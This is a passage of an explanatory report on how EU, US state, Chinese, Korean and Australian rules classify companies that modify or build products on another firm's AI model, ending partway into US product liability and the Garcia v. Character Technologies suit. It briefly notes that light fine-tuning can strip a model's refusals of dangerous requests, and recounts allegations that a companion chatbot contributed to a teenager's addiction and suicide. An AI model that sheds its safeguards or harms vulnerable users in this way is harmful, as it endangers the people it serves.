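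Cursor could also argue that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose, but that argument is weak because the Commission includes code in its definition of text and Composer 2 started as a general model. If the argument fails, Cursor is the provider of Composer 2 under the Act, even though Cursor started from Moonshot's weights.

The 10²⁵ threshold could create a larger burden. To decide whether a model crosses it, the Commission counts the company's own training compute plus the compute used to train any weights the company started from. Composer 2's total is about four times the compute used to train its base model, Kimi K2.5, so it would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than about 2.5 × 10²⁴.

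K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token. If the smaller number is used in the Commission's formula, as is usual for such models, K2.5 would pass 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at about 13 trillion training tokens. Some far smaller models in the Commission's examples were trained on 36 trillion. Composer 2 could therefore plausibly be a systemic-risk model under the Act even if K2.5 is not.

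Adding up compute in this way also leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company modifies it with a further 2 × 10²⁴. The modified model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, but the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so it is not the modified model's provider under the one-third rule. The original developer's model remains below the threshold. The Commission could still rely on its underlying test of whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

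### What a new model provider owes

Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has these duties only for the modification. The seller of version 6 would document its own training and summarise the data it added. If it doesn't supply the model to other companies, it may have nobody to give information to.

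The Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk from the documentation duties and the need for a representative. Moonshot probably couldn't use this exemption for K3, because the Commission disqualifies licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. The seller of version 6 couldn't use it either while keeping the model's weights private.

Providers of systemic-risk models have much heavier duties. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. If a company modifies a systemic-risk model and crosses the one-third threshold, the Act presumes that the new model also has systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen how such extensive retraining would change the risks. The company probably has to assess the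 whole modified model, since it could hardly evaluate the risks of its own training separately from the abilities the model already had.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice may be due before training ends, because companies plan and reserve computers in advance. The company can include evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Safety measures do not justify an exemption, because in the Commission's view they reduce a risk that still exists.

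A specialised company might have a good case that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission compares models with the best at the time, so the standard rises as AI improves. By late 2026, a contract model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP could be far behind the strongest general models. The company would still have to prove this, for instance with benchmark results and details of the training.

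Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, but this does not give them a legal presumption that they comply. Only official technical standards can do that, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

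### Becoming a provider without any retraining

A company can become the provider of a model it has not changed if the developer has excluded the EU market and the company sells a product built on that model there anyway.

The developer is normally the provider of its model, regardless of how the model reaches the EU. If the developer supplies the model to an application company in the EU, it has put the model on the market there. If it supplies an application company outside the EU that sells its product in the EU, the model enters the market as part of that product, and the developer is still the provider.

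A developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of its model in the EU, including in products intended for sale there. The company that puts the model into such a product then becomes the model's provider.

Suppose a company in Singapore builds version 3 of the contract assistant, which adds only instructions and document retrieval. The model's licence prohibits use in the EU, but the company sells the assistant to a law firm in Paris. The company is now responsible for a model it never trained. Because it didn't modify the model either, the limit on modifiers' duties does not apply. It would have to document a training process it never saw and summarise data that only the developer has. If the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the systemic-risk duties would apply as well.

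In practice, the company would need to change models or get the developer's help. The developer has little reason to help a customer sell in a market it has chosen to avoid, and might sue the company for breaching the licence.

The rule closes a loophole, though it looks harsh. Without it, a developer could add one sentence to its licence and let other companies bring its model into the EU, and nobody would be responsible for the model there.

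The Commission gives no sample wording for a "clear and unequivocal" exclusion. A prohibition in the licence would probably be enough, but merely not advertising in Europe would not. Open-weight models are harder to assess, because the Commission also treats uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU as putting it on the market. A developer that uploaded a model this way without blocking European downloads might still be the provider, whatever its licence prohibited.

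### US laws and the 10²⁶ threshold

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a much higher threshold. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

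According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. When one company retrains another's model, whether the law covers the second company can depend on whose compute counts. Suppose the original training took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the retraining adds 2 × 10²⁵. The total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither company's share does.

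SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person has used or intends to use, which suggests that each company should count only its own. If the last company to train a model had to count all the compute used to train it, anyone who briefly fine-tuned a frontier model would become a frontier developer, a strange result for a law aimed at a few very large companies. If each company counts only its own compute, the model in the example would exceed the threshold but have no frontier developer.

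Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A California Assembly analysis notes that an earlier version of the bill set this figure at $100 million. The EU's one-third rule has no revenue test, so it can apply to a small start-up with an unusually large training budget.

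Both retrained versions of the contract assistant are far below California's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Version 6 took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the original model's training, which is a fortieth of the threshold. Composer 2 is probably below the threshold too. The combined total would reach it only if training Kimi K2.5 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 130 trillion training tokens by the same calculation as before.

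California had earlier considered a separate threshold for fine-tuning in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the California Assembly analysis, fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created another covered model. This is close to the EU's one-third rule if the original model took 10²⁶ operations. If the original took 10²⁷, the EU threshold would rise to 3.3 × 10²⁶, while California's would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁵.

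New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate large frontier developers, and both take effect at the start of 2027. New York uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California. For a company close to a compute threshold, whether the law applies can depend on how each state counts training inherited from another developer.

### Whether compute is a good measure of change

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Its main advantage is that a company can usually estimate it before training. A company planning version 6 can work out which duties it will have, budget for them and notify the Commission in time. A test based on behaviour could be applied only after training, and the company and the regulator could disagree about which behaviour to measure.

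The Commission defends the relative threshold by arguing that larger models need more compute for the same modification. If two companies train on identical data, the one whose model is ten times larger uses about ten times as much compute. A fixed threshold would penalise that company for the size of its model.

But the threshold also rises with the amount of data the original developer used. One model in the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A company could train it on another 12 trillion before becoming its provider. Another model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its limit would be 1.1 trillion. The larger model has the lower limit, in both tokens and total compute, because it was trained on much less data.

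A more serious objection is that the amount of compute used in retraining is a poor guide to what a company taught the model. A little training can change a model a lot, as Harvey's results with Tenet suggest. A short round of fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which might increase its risks more than months of training on contracts would.

The European Commission could respond that the one-third figure is only indicative. On that view, a company that removed the safeguards from a systemic-risk model could become its provider with much less training, because it had significantly changed the risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third figure. A company that relied on this answer could reasonably object if the Commission then applied a stricter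 test.

Training compute also does not measure what a harness adds. The seller of version 4, the agent, did no training. It is the provider of an AI system, but the systemic-risk duties apply only to providers of models, so improving the harness does not bring the seller under those duties, even if the agent is very capable. The model's developer is expected to consider how others might use its model with tools, but it may know little about a particular customer's software.

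The one-third rule measures a company's investment better than it measures how much the model changed. A company that uses that much compute for training can probably afford to document it and has almost certainly produced a noticeably different model. The rule is much less reliable at identifying companies that made a model more dangerous with little compute. The Commission expected few companies to cross the threshold in 2025 and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

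### Pressure to raise the EU threshold

The European Commission's official download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), lists only the July 2025 text. Most of the pressure for change concerns the 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

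The Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. The Commission does not appear to have changed the figure since.

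The Commission can adjust the threshold through a delegated act, without passing a new law. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the fallback for systemic-risk models of unknown size would rise from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Composer 2 would probably no longer be a candidate for the systemic-risk duties, but Cursor would still be well over the one-third threshold and have to document its training.

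## How China, South Korea, Australia and US states classify products that call another company's model

China, South Korea, Australia, Colorado and California classify ordinary AI products without counting the compute used to train them. Chinese and Korean regulators still ask whether a company has changed the model it builds on. The Australian and US state rules depend mostly on what people can do with the product.

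### China's two approval routes

Under China's 2023 interim measures, a host that sells API access to a model and a company that builds a public product on that API are both "providers". If a provider's service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", it must be filed or registered through a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. A company with its own model needs a full filing, while a company whose application directly calls an already filed model needs only a registration.

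ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* says China's rules generally cover every generative AI product open to the public, whether through a chat page or an API, but calls their scope somewhat unclear. The official wording could suggest that they cover only news and social media. On ChinaTalk's reading, a contract assistant that anyone can sign up for would need approval. AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that sells compliance services, says genuine internal use generally falls outside the system. An assistant sold only to law firms is harder to classify because it is neither internal nor open to everyone.

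Filing is much more demanding than registration. ChinaTalk reports that the authorities test a model directly over several rounds before they accept a full filing. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), another vendor's guide, estimates three to six months for a filing, which needs both provincial and national review. Registration needs only provincial review, but the local office can still question an application, and AppInChina warns that approval is not automatic.

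#### What would require a full filing

The thin chat window in version 2 is the standard case for registration, if the model behind it is on the CAC's list. Registration is slightly less certain for the document assistant in version 3. AppInChina thinks registration may be available for a product that adds prompt templates without changing the model's weights. It expects the same for most products that retrieve documents, though the result depends on the product's design and how the local office views it.

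Version 5 probably needs a full filing because the seller has changed the weights. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a company must make a full filing if it develops or "significantly" modifies a model, so one that trained only a small LoRA correction could argue that it needs only registration. Neither guide gives a figure for how much training is significant. A company planning version 5 would benefit from asking the local office before it pays for the training, since an unfavourable answer could delay its launch by months.

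A company can also lose access to the lighter registration route without changing any model weights. AppInChina says registration will generally not be available if the company switches from a filed Chinese model to an overseas model that nobody has filed in China. A full filing is a poor substitute, because the company would have to answer the regulator's questions about a model whose training it never saw. Products that combine models could have the same problem, since one unfiled model would probably be enough to make such a product ineligible for registration. Fireworks AI's legal agent, for example, combined GLM 5.1 with Claude.

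The CAC says registration is open to applications that call a filed model "through an API interface or another method", in the translation used by AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*. "Another method" might cover a company that downloads a filed open-weight model and runs it unchanged on its own machines. If so, hosting the model would not by itself require a new filing. Similarly, hosting alone does not make a company a model service under the Kimi K3 licence.

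#### What the application must display

Once a product is live, its seller must show the model's name and the filing or registration number in a conspicuous place or on the product's details page. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) already described this duty in April 2025. It applies however few users a product has, whereas the K3 licence sets a threshold of 100 million monthly users.

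Users may learn less about a heavily retrained product. A company that files its own version of a model would presumably display that version's name, which need not include the name of the original model. If so, a company like Cursor could comply by displaying "Composer 2" without mentioning Kimi.

#### How many companies use each route

By 28 February 2026 the CAC had counted 796 filed services and 481 registered applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 of those filings and 330 of those registrations came in 2025.

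Registrations made up about a quarter of filings and registrations combined at the end of 2024, but almost half of those the CAC added in January and February 2026. The rising share may mean that building on a filed model is becoming more common, or that local offices are enforcing the registration rule more actively.

Registration may not be enough in China, which has a separate register for algorithms. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual filing" requirement under which generative products also need an algorithm filing. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains that, under China's rules on synthetic content, the algorithm duty covers both the company that offers the service and the company that gives it technical support, if their services can influence public opinion. A model developer that never deals with the public can therefore have to file alongside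 its customer. ChinaTalk describes the algorithm filing as largely a formality, so the extra burden is probably small compared with a full model filing.

### South Korea's developers and AI-using operators

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, divides AI businesses into those that develop and supply AI and those that use it to offer products or services. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) cautions that these categories don't match the EU's "provider" and "deployer", and that a company in either EU category could be in either Korean one. For example, the seller of the document assistant is very likely a provider under the EU Act because it built a system, but under the Korean Act it is mainly a business that uses someone else's AI.

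The Korean law firm Shin & Kim gives Naver's HyperCLOVA and OpenAI's ChatGPT as examples of what an AI developer supplies. According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, which summarises the government's decree and guidelines, an AI-using operator offers products or services using AI that it obtained "directly or indirectly" from a developer. That wording covers a company that calls a model through an API, and "indirectly" suggests that it also covers one that buys access through a relay.

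Under the guidelines, a business falls in the AI-using category whether it uses a finished AI system to provide a service or builds a model into a larger system and sells that. Versions 2 and 3 of the contract assistant therefore get the same classification, even though version 3 took far more work. The seller does not have to determine whether its supplier sold it a finished system or only a model. In the EU, that distinction can change the result for a thin chat window.

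#### When an application company becomes a developer

According to ZwillGen, developing AI under South Korea's test includes modifying it in a way that significantly affects the system's performance. This could produce very different results from the EU's one-third rule. For example, Tenet's improvement over the original Kimi K3 on Harvey's legal tasks is hard to call insignificant. A company that sold such a model in South Korea would have a weak argument that it was not a developer, even if it trained the model with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

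A performance test reflects the differences customers notice better than a compute test does. But a company cannot be sure of the result until it has finished training, and the result depends on which tasks the tester measures. For example, a model fine-tuned to review contracts may be twice as good at finding risky clauses and slightly worse at everything else.

The test also refers to the system's performance, which could cover changes to the software around a model, such as adding document retrieval, which can improve an assistant's answers as much as fine-tuning can. The guidelines seem to rule out that reading for most products, because they treat building a model into a larger system as use. That reading might still be arguable for an agent with unusually elaborate software around its model.

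ZwillGen notes that a business that outsources development may still count as the developer if it has enough control over the design. A law firm that gives a contractor detailed specifications for a new contract-review model could meet this test, but one that asks only for "something that reviews contracts" and accepts the result probably would not. The EU definition does not expressly set this condition for outsourced development.

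#### What the categories change

One company can be in both Korean categories. Shin & Kim give the example of a business that develops its own generative AI and uses it to offer loan screening. The seller of version 5 would probably be in both too, because it develops a modified model and sells a service built on it.

For many products, a company's duties depend more on the kind of service than on the category. Companies that offer generative or "high-impact" AI services have to give users advance notice and label the results. The seller of version 3 therefore has to tell its customers that they are using AI, even though the product calls someone else's model. Those who only use AI products fall outside the Act. A law firm whose lawyers consult the assistant is probably such a user, but it could become an AI-using operator if it gave clients their own access.

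The government is giving companies a grace period of at least a year, according to the US International Trade Administration, and will generally hold off on investigations and fines unless an AI system causes serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. It has also set up a help desk for companies that cannot tell which duties they have.

### Australia's generators and distributors

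Australia's rules come from its online safety regulator, eSafety, and target harmful material. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) applies to "designated internet services", a broad group that includes apps, websites and file storage. The harmful material includes child sexual exploitation, terrorist propaganda, extreme violence and some content about drugs. It can be text, sound or images, whether or not a computer generated it.

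Two of the categories matter to AI companies. A "high impact generative AI" service lets users generate material and could produce seriously harmful content. A "model distribution platform" makes models available for other people to use. Neither category depends on who trained the model. A company that offers an image generator built on a downloaded model can be in the first category, and a website that stores other people's models can be in the second even if it runs none of them.

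The duties differ because the companies control different things. A company that runs a generator can filter prompts and block outputs. A distribution platform loses control of a model once someone downloads it, but it can set conditions for uploading and remove models that break those conditions. eSafety's *Schedule 6* (2025), a later code covering other material such as pornography and self-harm, gives each category its own table of duties. High-impact generative services normally have to assess their risk under the code, while distribution platforms follow a fixed set of measures without that assessment.

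#### Hugging Face and the "nudify" services

In September 2025 eSafety took action against a company whose services turned photographs of real people into fake nude images. eSafety (2025) said the company had failed to put in safeguards and had advertised options such as "schoolgirl" images. The services were getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. By November the company had withdrawn from the country.

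eSafety announced the withdrawal together with a change at Hugging Face, the platform from which many companies download open-weight models. It had warned Hugging Face that Australians were misusing some of the models on the site to create child sexual exploitation material. Hugging Face did not make those images, but eSafety regards such platforms as "gatekeepers", much like app stores.

Hugging Face changed its terms so that all account holders must reduce the risk of people using their uploaded models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. BABL AI's *eSafety Forces Major ‘Nudify’ Provider Out of Australia* explains that the platform must also enforce those terms or risk penalties. The maximum penalty for breaking an industry code or standard is 49.5 million Australian dollars, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner closed investigation into technology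 company*.

The change affects companies that eSafety has never contacted. If the seller of version 5 publishes its fine-tuned weights on Hugging Face, it becomes an account holder with a duty under the new terms, wherever it is based. It could become a model distribution platform if it built its own download page for models, but not just by uploading a model to someone else's site. Services are expected to check this themselves. In correspondence released in June, eSafety (2026) recommended that a service consider whether it was a model distribution platform.

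The contract assistant is otherwise unlikely to fall into the high-impact category. Versions 3 and 5 can refuse requests unrelated to contracts, which leaves little risk that someone will use them to generate prohibited material. Version 2 passes almost anything to the model, so its classification depends heavily on what the host's filters catch. If the seller chooses a host with weak filters, or turns the filters off, the same chat window could be classified as high-impact.

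### Colorado's developers and deployers

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the new law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January start date.

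The new law applies to automated decision-making technology, which processes personal data and generates output that helps someone make a decision about a person. It imposes duties only if the technology "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of seven areas:

- education
- employment
- buying or renting a home
- financial services
- insurance
- health care
- essential government services

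Reviewing a supply contract between two companies is outside these areas. Deciding which freelancers to keep is also outside them, because the employment category covers only jobs that create or may create an employer–employee relationship. A version for landlords that reads rental applications alongside the draft lease and recommends which applicants to accept would fall within them.

#### Three ways to become a developer

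Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines a developer as a business that does any of the following:

- develops, sells, licenses or otherwise commercially offers technology that falls under the law
- develops a component that it designs, markets or contracts for use in such technology
- deliberately modifies other technology so that it falls under the law

The seller of the landlord version is a developer on the first ground, even if it didn't train a model. The company that developed the language model could be a developer on the second ground only if it intended, marketed or contracted for that kind of use. The law also excludes a component maker if someone else builds the component into covered technology without the maker's actual knowledge. That exclusion will usually cover a company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of API customers, since the company rarely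 knows what each customer has built.

The third ground depends on the system's use, not on whether the model was retrained. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A company may therefore make one by writing a single prompt that tells the model to rank tenants. A seller's work to make its contract model more accurate does not count, even if it takes months.

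When a customer changes a system's use, the law may leave nobody responsible for providing developer documentation. Suppose a property manager buys version 3 for supply contracts and adapts it to screen tenants for its own buildings. The seller stops being a developer if an unaffiliated company changes the system's use. The property manager is probably not a developer either, because the law excludes businesses that develop a system for their own use and don't offer it to others. The property manager still has duties as a deployer, but the law doesn't require the supplier to help it meet them. In a similar case under the EU's Article 25, the original provider would often have to help.

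#### What each category owes

A developer must give its customers instructions for use and human review, and describe the system's intended uses, inappropriate uses and known limitations. It must also describe the categories of training data, but only "to the extent known". This limit matters to an application company because its model supplier may have revealed little about the training data.

A deployer is a business that uses the technology for a covered decision. It must tell people beforehand, and if the decision goes against someone, it has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The law has no exemption for small businesses, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that it covers nonprofits too. California's rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January,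 are narrower because they apply only to businesses large enough to fall under the state's privacy law, and only when the technology substantially replaces a human decision.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would add the role of "midstream developer" for a company that builds covered technology into its own covered product and supplies that product to another business. The draft's example is a company that builds an application on third-party language models and sells it to customers who add their own data. A midstream developer would have to obtain, as far as possible, the documentation that upstream developers created under the law and pass it on.

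The phrase "midstream developer" appears in the draft rules but not in the law itself (Byte Back, 2026). The application company's duty to collect documents could also have no practical effect, because the company behind a general-purpose model has no reason to create those documents if it is not a developer under Colorado law.

#### When a chatbot is exempt

The law exempts technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to give information, answer questions or generate content, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. This exemption covers most thin chat interfaces. ZwillGen concludes that most general-purpose chatbots will fall outside the law as a result.

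A seller can meet the second condition by adding one sentence to its usage policy. That may still be reasonable, since a regulator can hardly expect every chatbot company to prepare for tenant screening. But a policy that nobody enforces will not stop a landlord from pasting in ten applications and asking which tenant looks most reliable. In that case the problem is the landlord's use, and the seller's exemption depends on whether its product was really configured for something else.

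Another exemption covers tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or present information for human review. A landlord could use an ordinary document assistant to summarise an applicant's references without the law applying to the assistant. If the assistant also added a score out of ten to each summary, the exemption would be much harder to claim.

The hardest question is often whether a person or the software made the decision. The state's interim draft of 6 October would presume that the technology influenced a decision if its output concerned the person affected, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the outcome was consistent with it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this confuses correlation with causation. The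 presumption would apply even if a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool.

Crenshaw's objection has some merit, but without a presumption almost any business could claim that its staff had reached the same answer on their own. The draft also lets a business rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. A landlord would therefore want the assistant to record what the reviewer read, and the seller could build this into the harness. The state must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027 and had not done so when Crenshaw wrote on 26 October.

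### Companion chatbots in California

California's SB 243 regulates a narrower kind of product, the companion chatbot, whoever built it. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* places duties on the "operator", defined as anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to Californian users. A company that rents a model, gives it a name and a personality, and offers it to Californians is an operator even if it wrote almost no software. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims stresses that the duties apply to anyone who makes such a chatbot available, not just its developer.

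A companion chatbot gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee restated this definition in a later analysis. Advertising a product as a general assistant does not by itself exempt it, because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do.

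Memory matters here for a different reason than in the dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI. A simple chat interface that forgets every conversation will struggle to sustain a relationship. The same interface could qualify if it had a stored history, a friendly tone and a name, even though the seller might have added all three in a day. A single line in the hidden instructions can therefore affect the classification more than months of fine-tuning on contracts.

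The law excludes bots used only for customer service, internal research or business operations. It also excludes certain video game characters and some voice-controlled speakers. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes over borderline cases, such as whether a customer's repeated exchanges with a chatbot amount to a sustained relationship. Versions 3 and 5 of the contract assistant probably fall outside the law, since few people will use a clause-checking tool for companionship.

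Operators have to meet transparency, safety and reporting duties, with extra protection for minors and for users who express suicidal thoughts. Most of these duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reports start in July 2027. Individuals can also sue under the law. These duties are heavy for a small company with a branded chat page, which may be able to detect a user in crisis only through the host's filters. It would need its own detection software or a supplier that offers it.

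Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which also starts on 1 January 2027, covers a wider range of conversational services. It requires operators to estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to AI, and have procedures for suicide and self-harm. Operators also must not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. That last rule could apply to a consumer contract assistant whose seller advertises it as "your own lawyer".

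The August draft of Colorado's rules would interpret "makes publicly available" as developing *and* offering a service. A company that only put its logo on a finished chatbot could argue that it had developed nothing, though that argument would not work under California's definition. The draft also covers offering a service to a third party by selling or licensing it, so the company that built the chatbot might be the operator instead. A chatbot open only to a company's own staff, behind a login, would not count as publicly available.

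### The same assistant in each place

The table assumes that the seller offers each version to the public for reviewing supply contracts, and that the original model is on China's list of filed models.

| Law | What decides the category | 2. Thin chat window | 3. Document assistant | 5. Lightly fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, interim measures | Whether the product calls a filed model or changes it | Registration | Usually registration | Probably full filing |
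| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Whether the company significantly changed the AI's performance | AI-using operator | AI-using operator | Probably developer and AI-using operator |
| Australia, online safety standard | What users can generate, or whether they can obtain models | High-impact service if its filters are weak | Probably not high-impact | Probably not high-impact |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Use in important decisions about people | Exempt with a suitable usage policy | Outside | Outside |
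| California, SB 243 | Whether the chatbot can meet social needs | Operator if it can sustain a relationship | Probably outside | Probably outside |

Fine-tuning changes the result only in China and South Korea. In Australia and the two US states, version 2 carries the most risk because an open chat page can be used for almost anything, even though its seller has done the least work. In those places, narrowing a product to one task is often a cheaper way to avoid duties than changing its model or supplier.

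The host can also change the seller's legal position by replacing the model behind an API. In China, a registered application might then be calling a newer model that nobody has filed, and the model name on its details page would be wrong. In Colorado, the seller of the landlord version would remain a developer, but it would have to notify its customers within a reasonable time if it knew, or should have known, that the new model was likely to materially affect the recommendations. Sellers in both places have reason to ask for a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees advance notice of a change.

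## Who pays when a product built on another company's model causes harm

Most regulatory duties on AI companies apply before any harm occurs. If a product injures someone, a court has to decide whether the application company, the model's supplier (its developer, host or both), or all of them should pay. US courts have begun to apply rules they developed for machine parts. The European Union has written new rules that expressly cover software.

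### The American rule for component parts

Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes, even if the company was careful. When a product contains parts from several companies, the maker of the finished product is generally responsible for the whole. A company that supplied only one part has much more protection.

Many US courts take the rule for suppliers from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law published in 1997. It makes a supplier liable for "harm to persons or property" in two situations:

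- the component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm
- the supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted this rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (Drowota, 2001). Komatsu had sold metal presses to a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Each press had a light curtain, which stopped the line if anything broke an infrared beam. On the last press, a robot stood in the beam's path, so the line could run only with that curtain off. A worker was reaching in to remove scrap when a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed the worker's hand.

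Another company had designed the layout to the factory's specifications. The worker's own expert criticised the line as a whole, not the press by itself. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. The appeals court then asked Tennessee's highest court whether state law protected component suppliers in this way, and the Tennessee court said it did.

In a contract assistant, the language model is like the press, and the harness is like the rest of the line. The Restatement's reason for protecting suppliers also applies here. Without the rule, a supplier would need enough expertise to review every customer's design. That would be expensive for a company that sells presses, and nearly impossible for one that sells API access to thousands of software companies.

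The protection depends on how involved the supplier is. According to the Restatement's commentary, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a component specifically for the finished product, helps to change the product so that the component fits, or has a large role in choosing the component. Providing technical services or advice is not enough by itself, and neither is building a part to the buyer's specifications. A host that publishes documentation and answers support questions is therefore probably protected, while a developer whose engineers train a special model for the contract assistant and help rewrite its harness probably isn't.

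California applies the same test for substantial participation in its jury instructions (*CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, on Justia). But product liability is mainly state law, so the details can vary by state.

A supplier can also be liable without participating if the model is defective. It isn't clear what counts as a defect in a general-purpose language model. Every such model sometimes overlooks a clause, and a court might not call this a defect if the supplier never promised that it wouldn't happen. A model that regularly read "shall not" as "shall" would be more likely to count as defective, because the fault would be present in every product built on it.

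### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the component rule to an AI company in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The court took the facts alleged in the complaint as true for the purposes of the ruling.

Character.AI is an app for chatting with AI characters. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14. Within a couple of months he was addicted, according to the lawsuit his mother, Megan Garcia, later filed. He withdrew from his family, left his school basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the app. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the character. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

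The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed the language model LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it publicly in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. In May 2023 the company became a Google Cloud customer and received specialised chips, in exchange for a note that Google could convert into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a non-exclusive licence to the company's model, and rehired both founders.

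Character Technologies had its own language model, so it was not an ordinary application company that called Google's model through an API. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies' model "was invented and initially built at Google".

#### Why the app could be a product

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have put it outside product liability. US courts had traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. They had also refused to treat ideas and words as products. In one case the Florida court cited, a mother who claimed that a video game had inspired the player who stabbed her son lost because the alleged harm came from the game's ideas.

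By contrast, a Florida trial court held in a 2022 case that the app of the ride-hailing company Lyft was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who said the app's design had distracted the driver. The court reasoned that the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the information it displayed.

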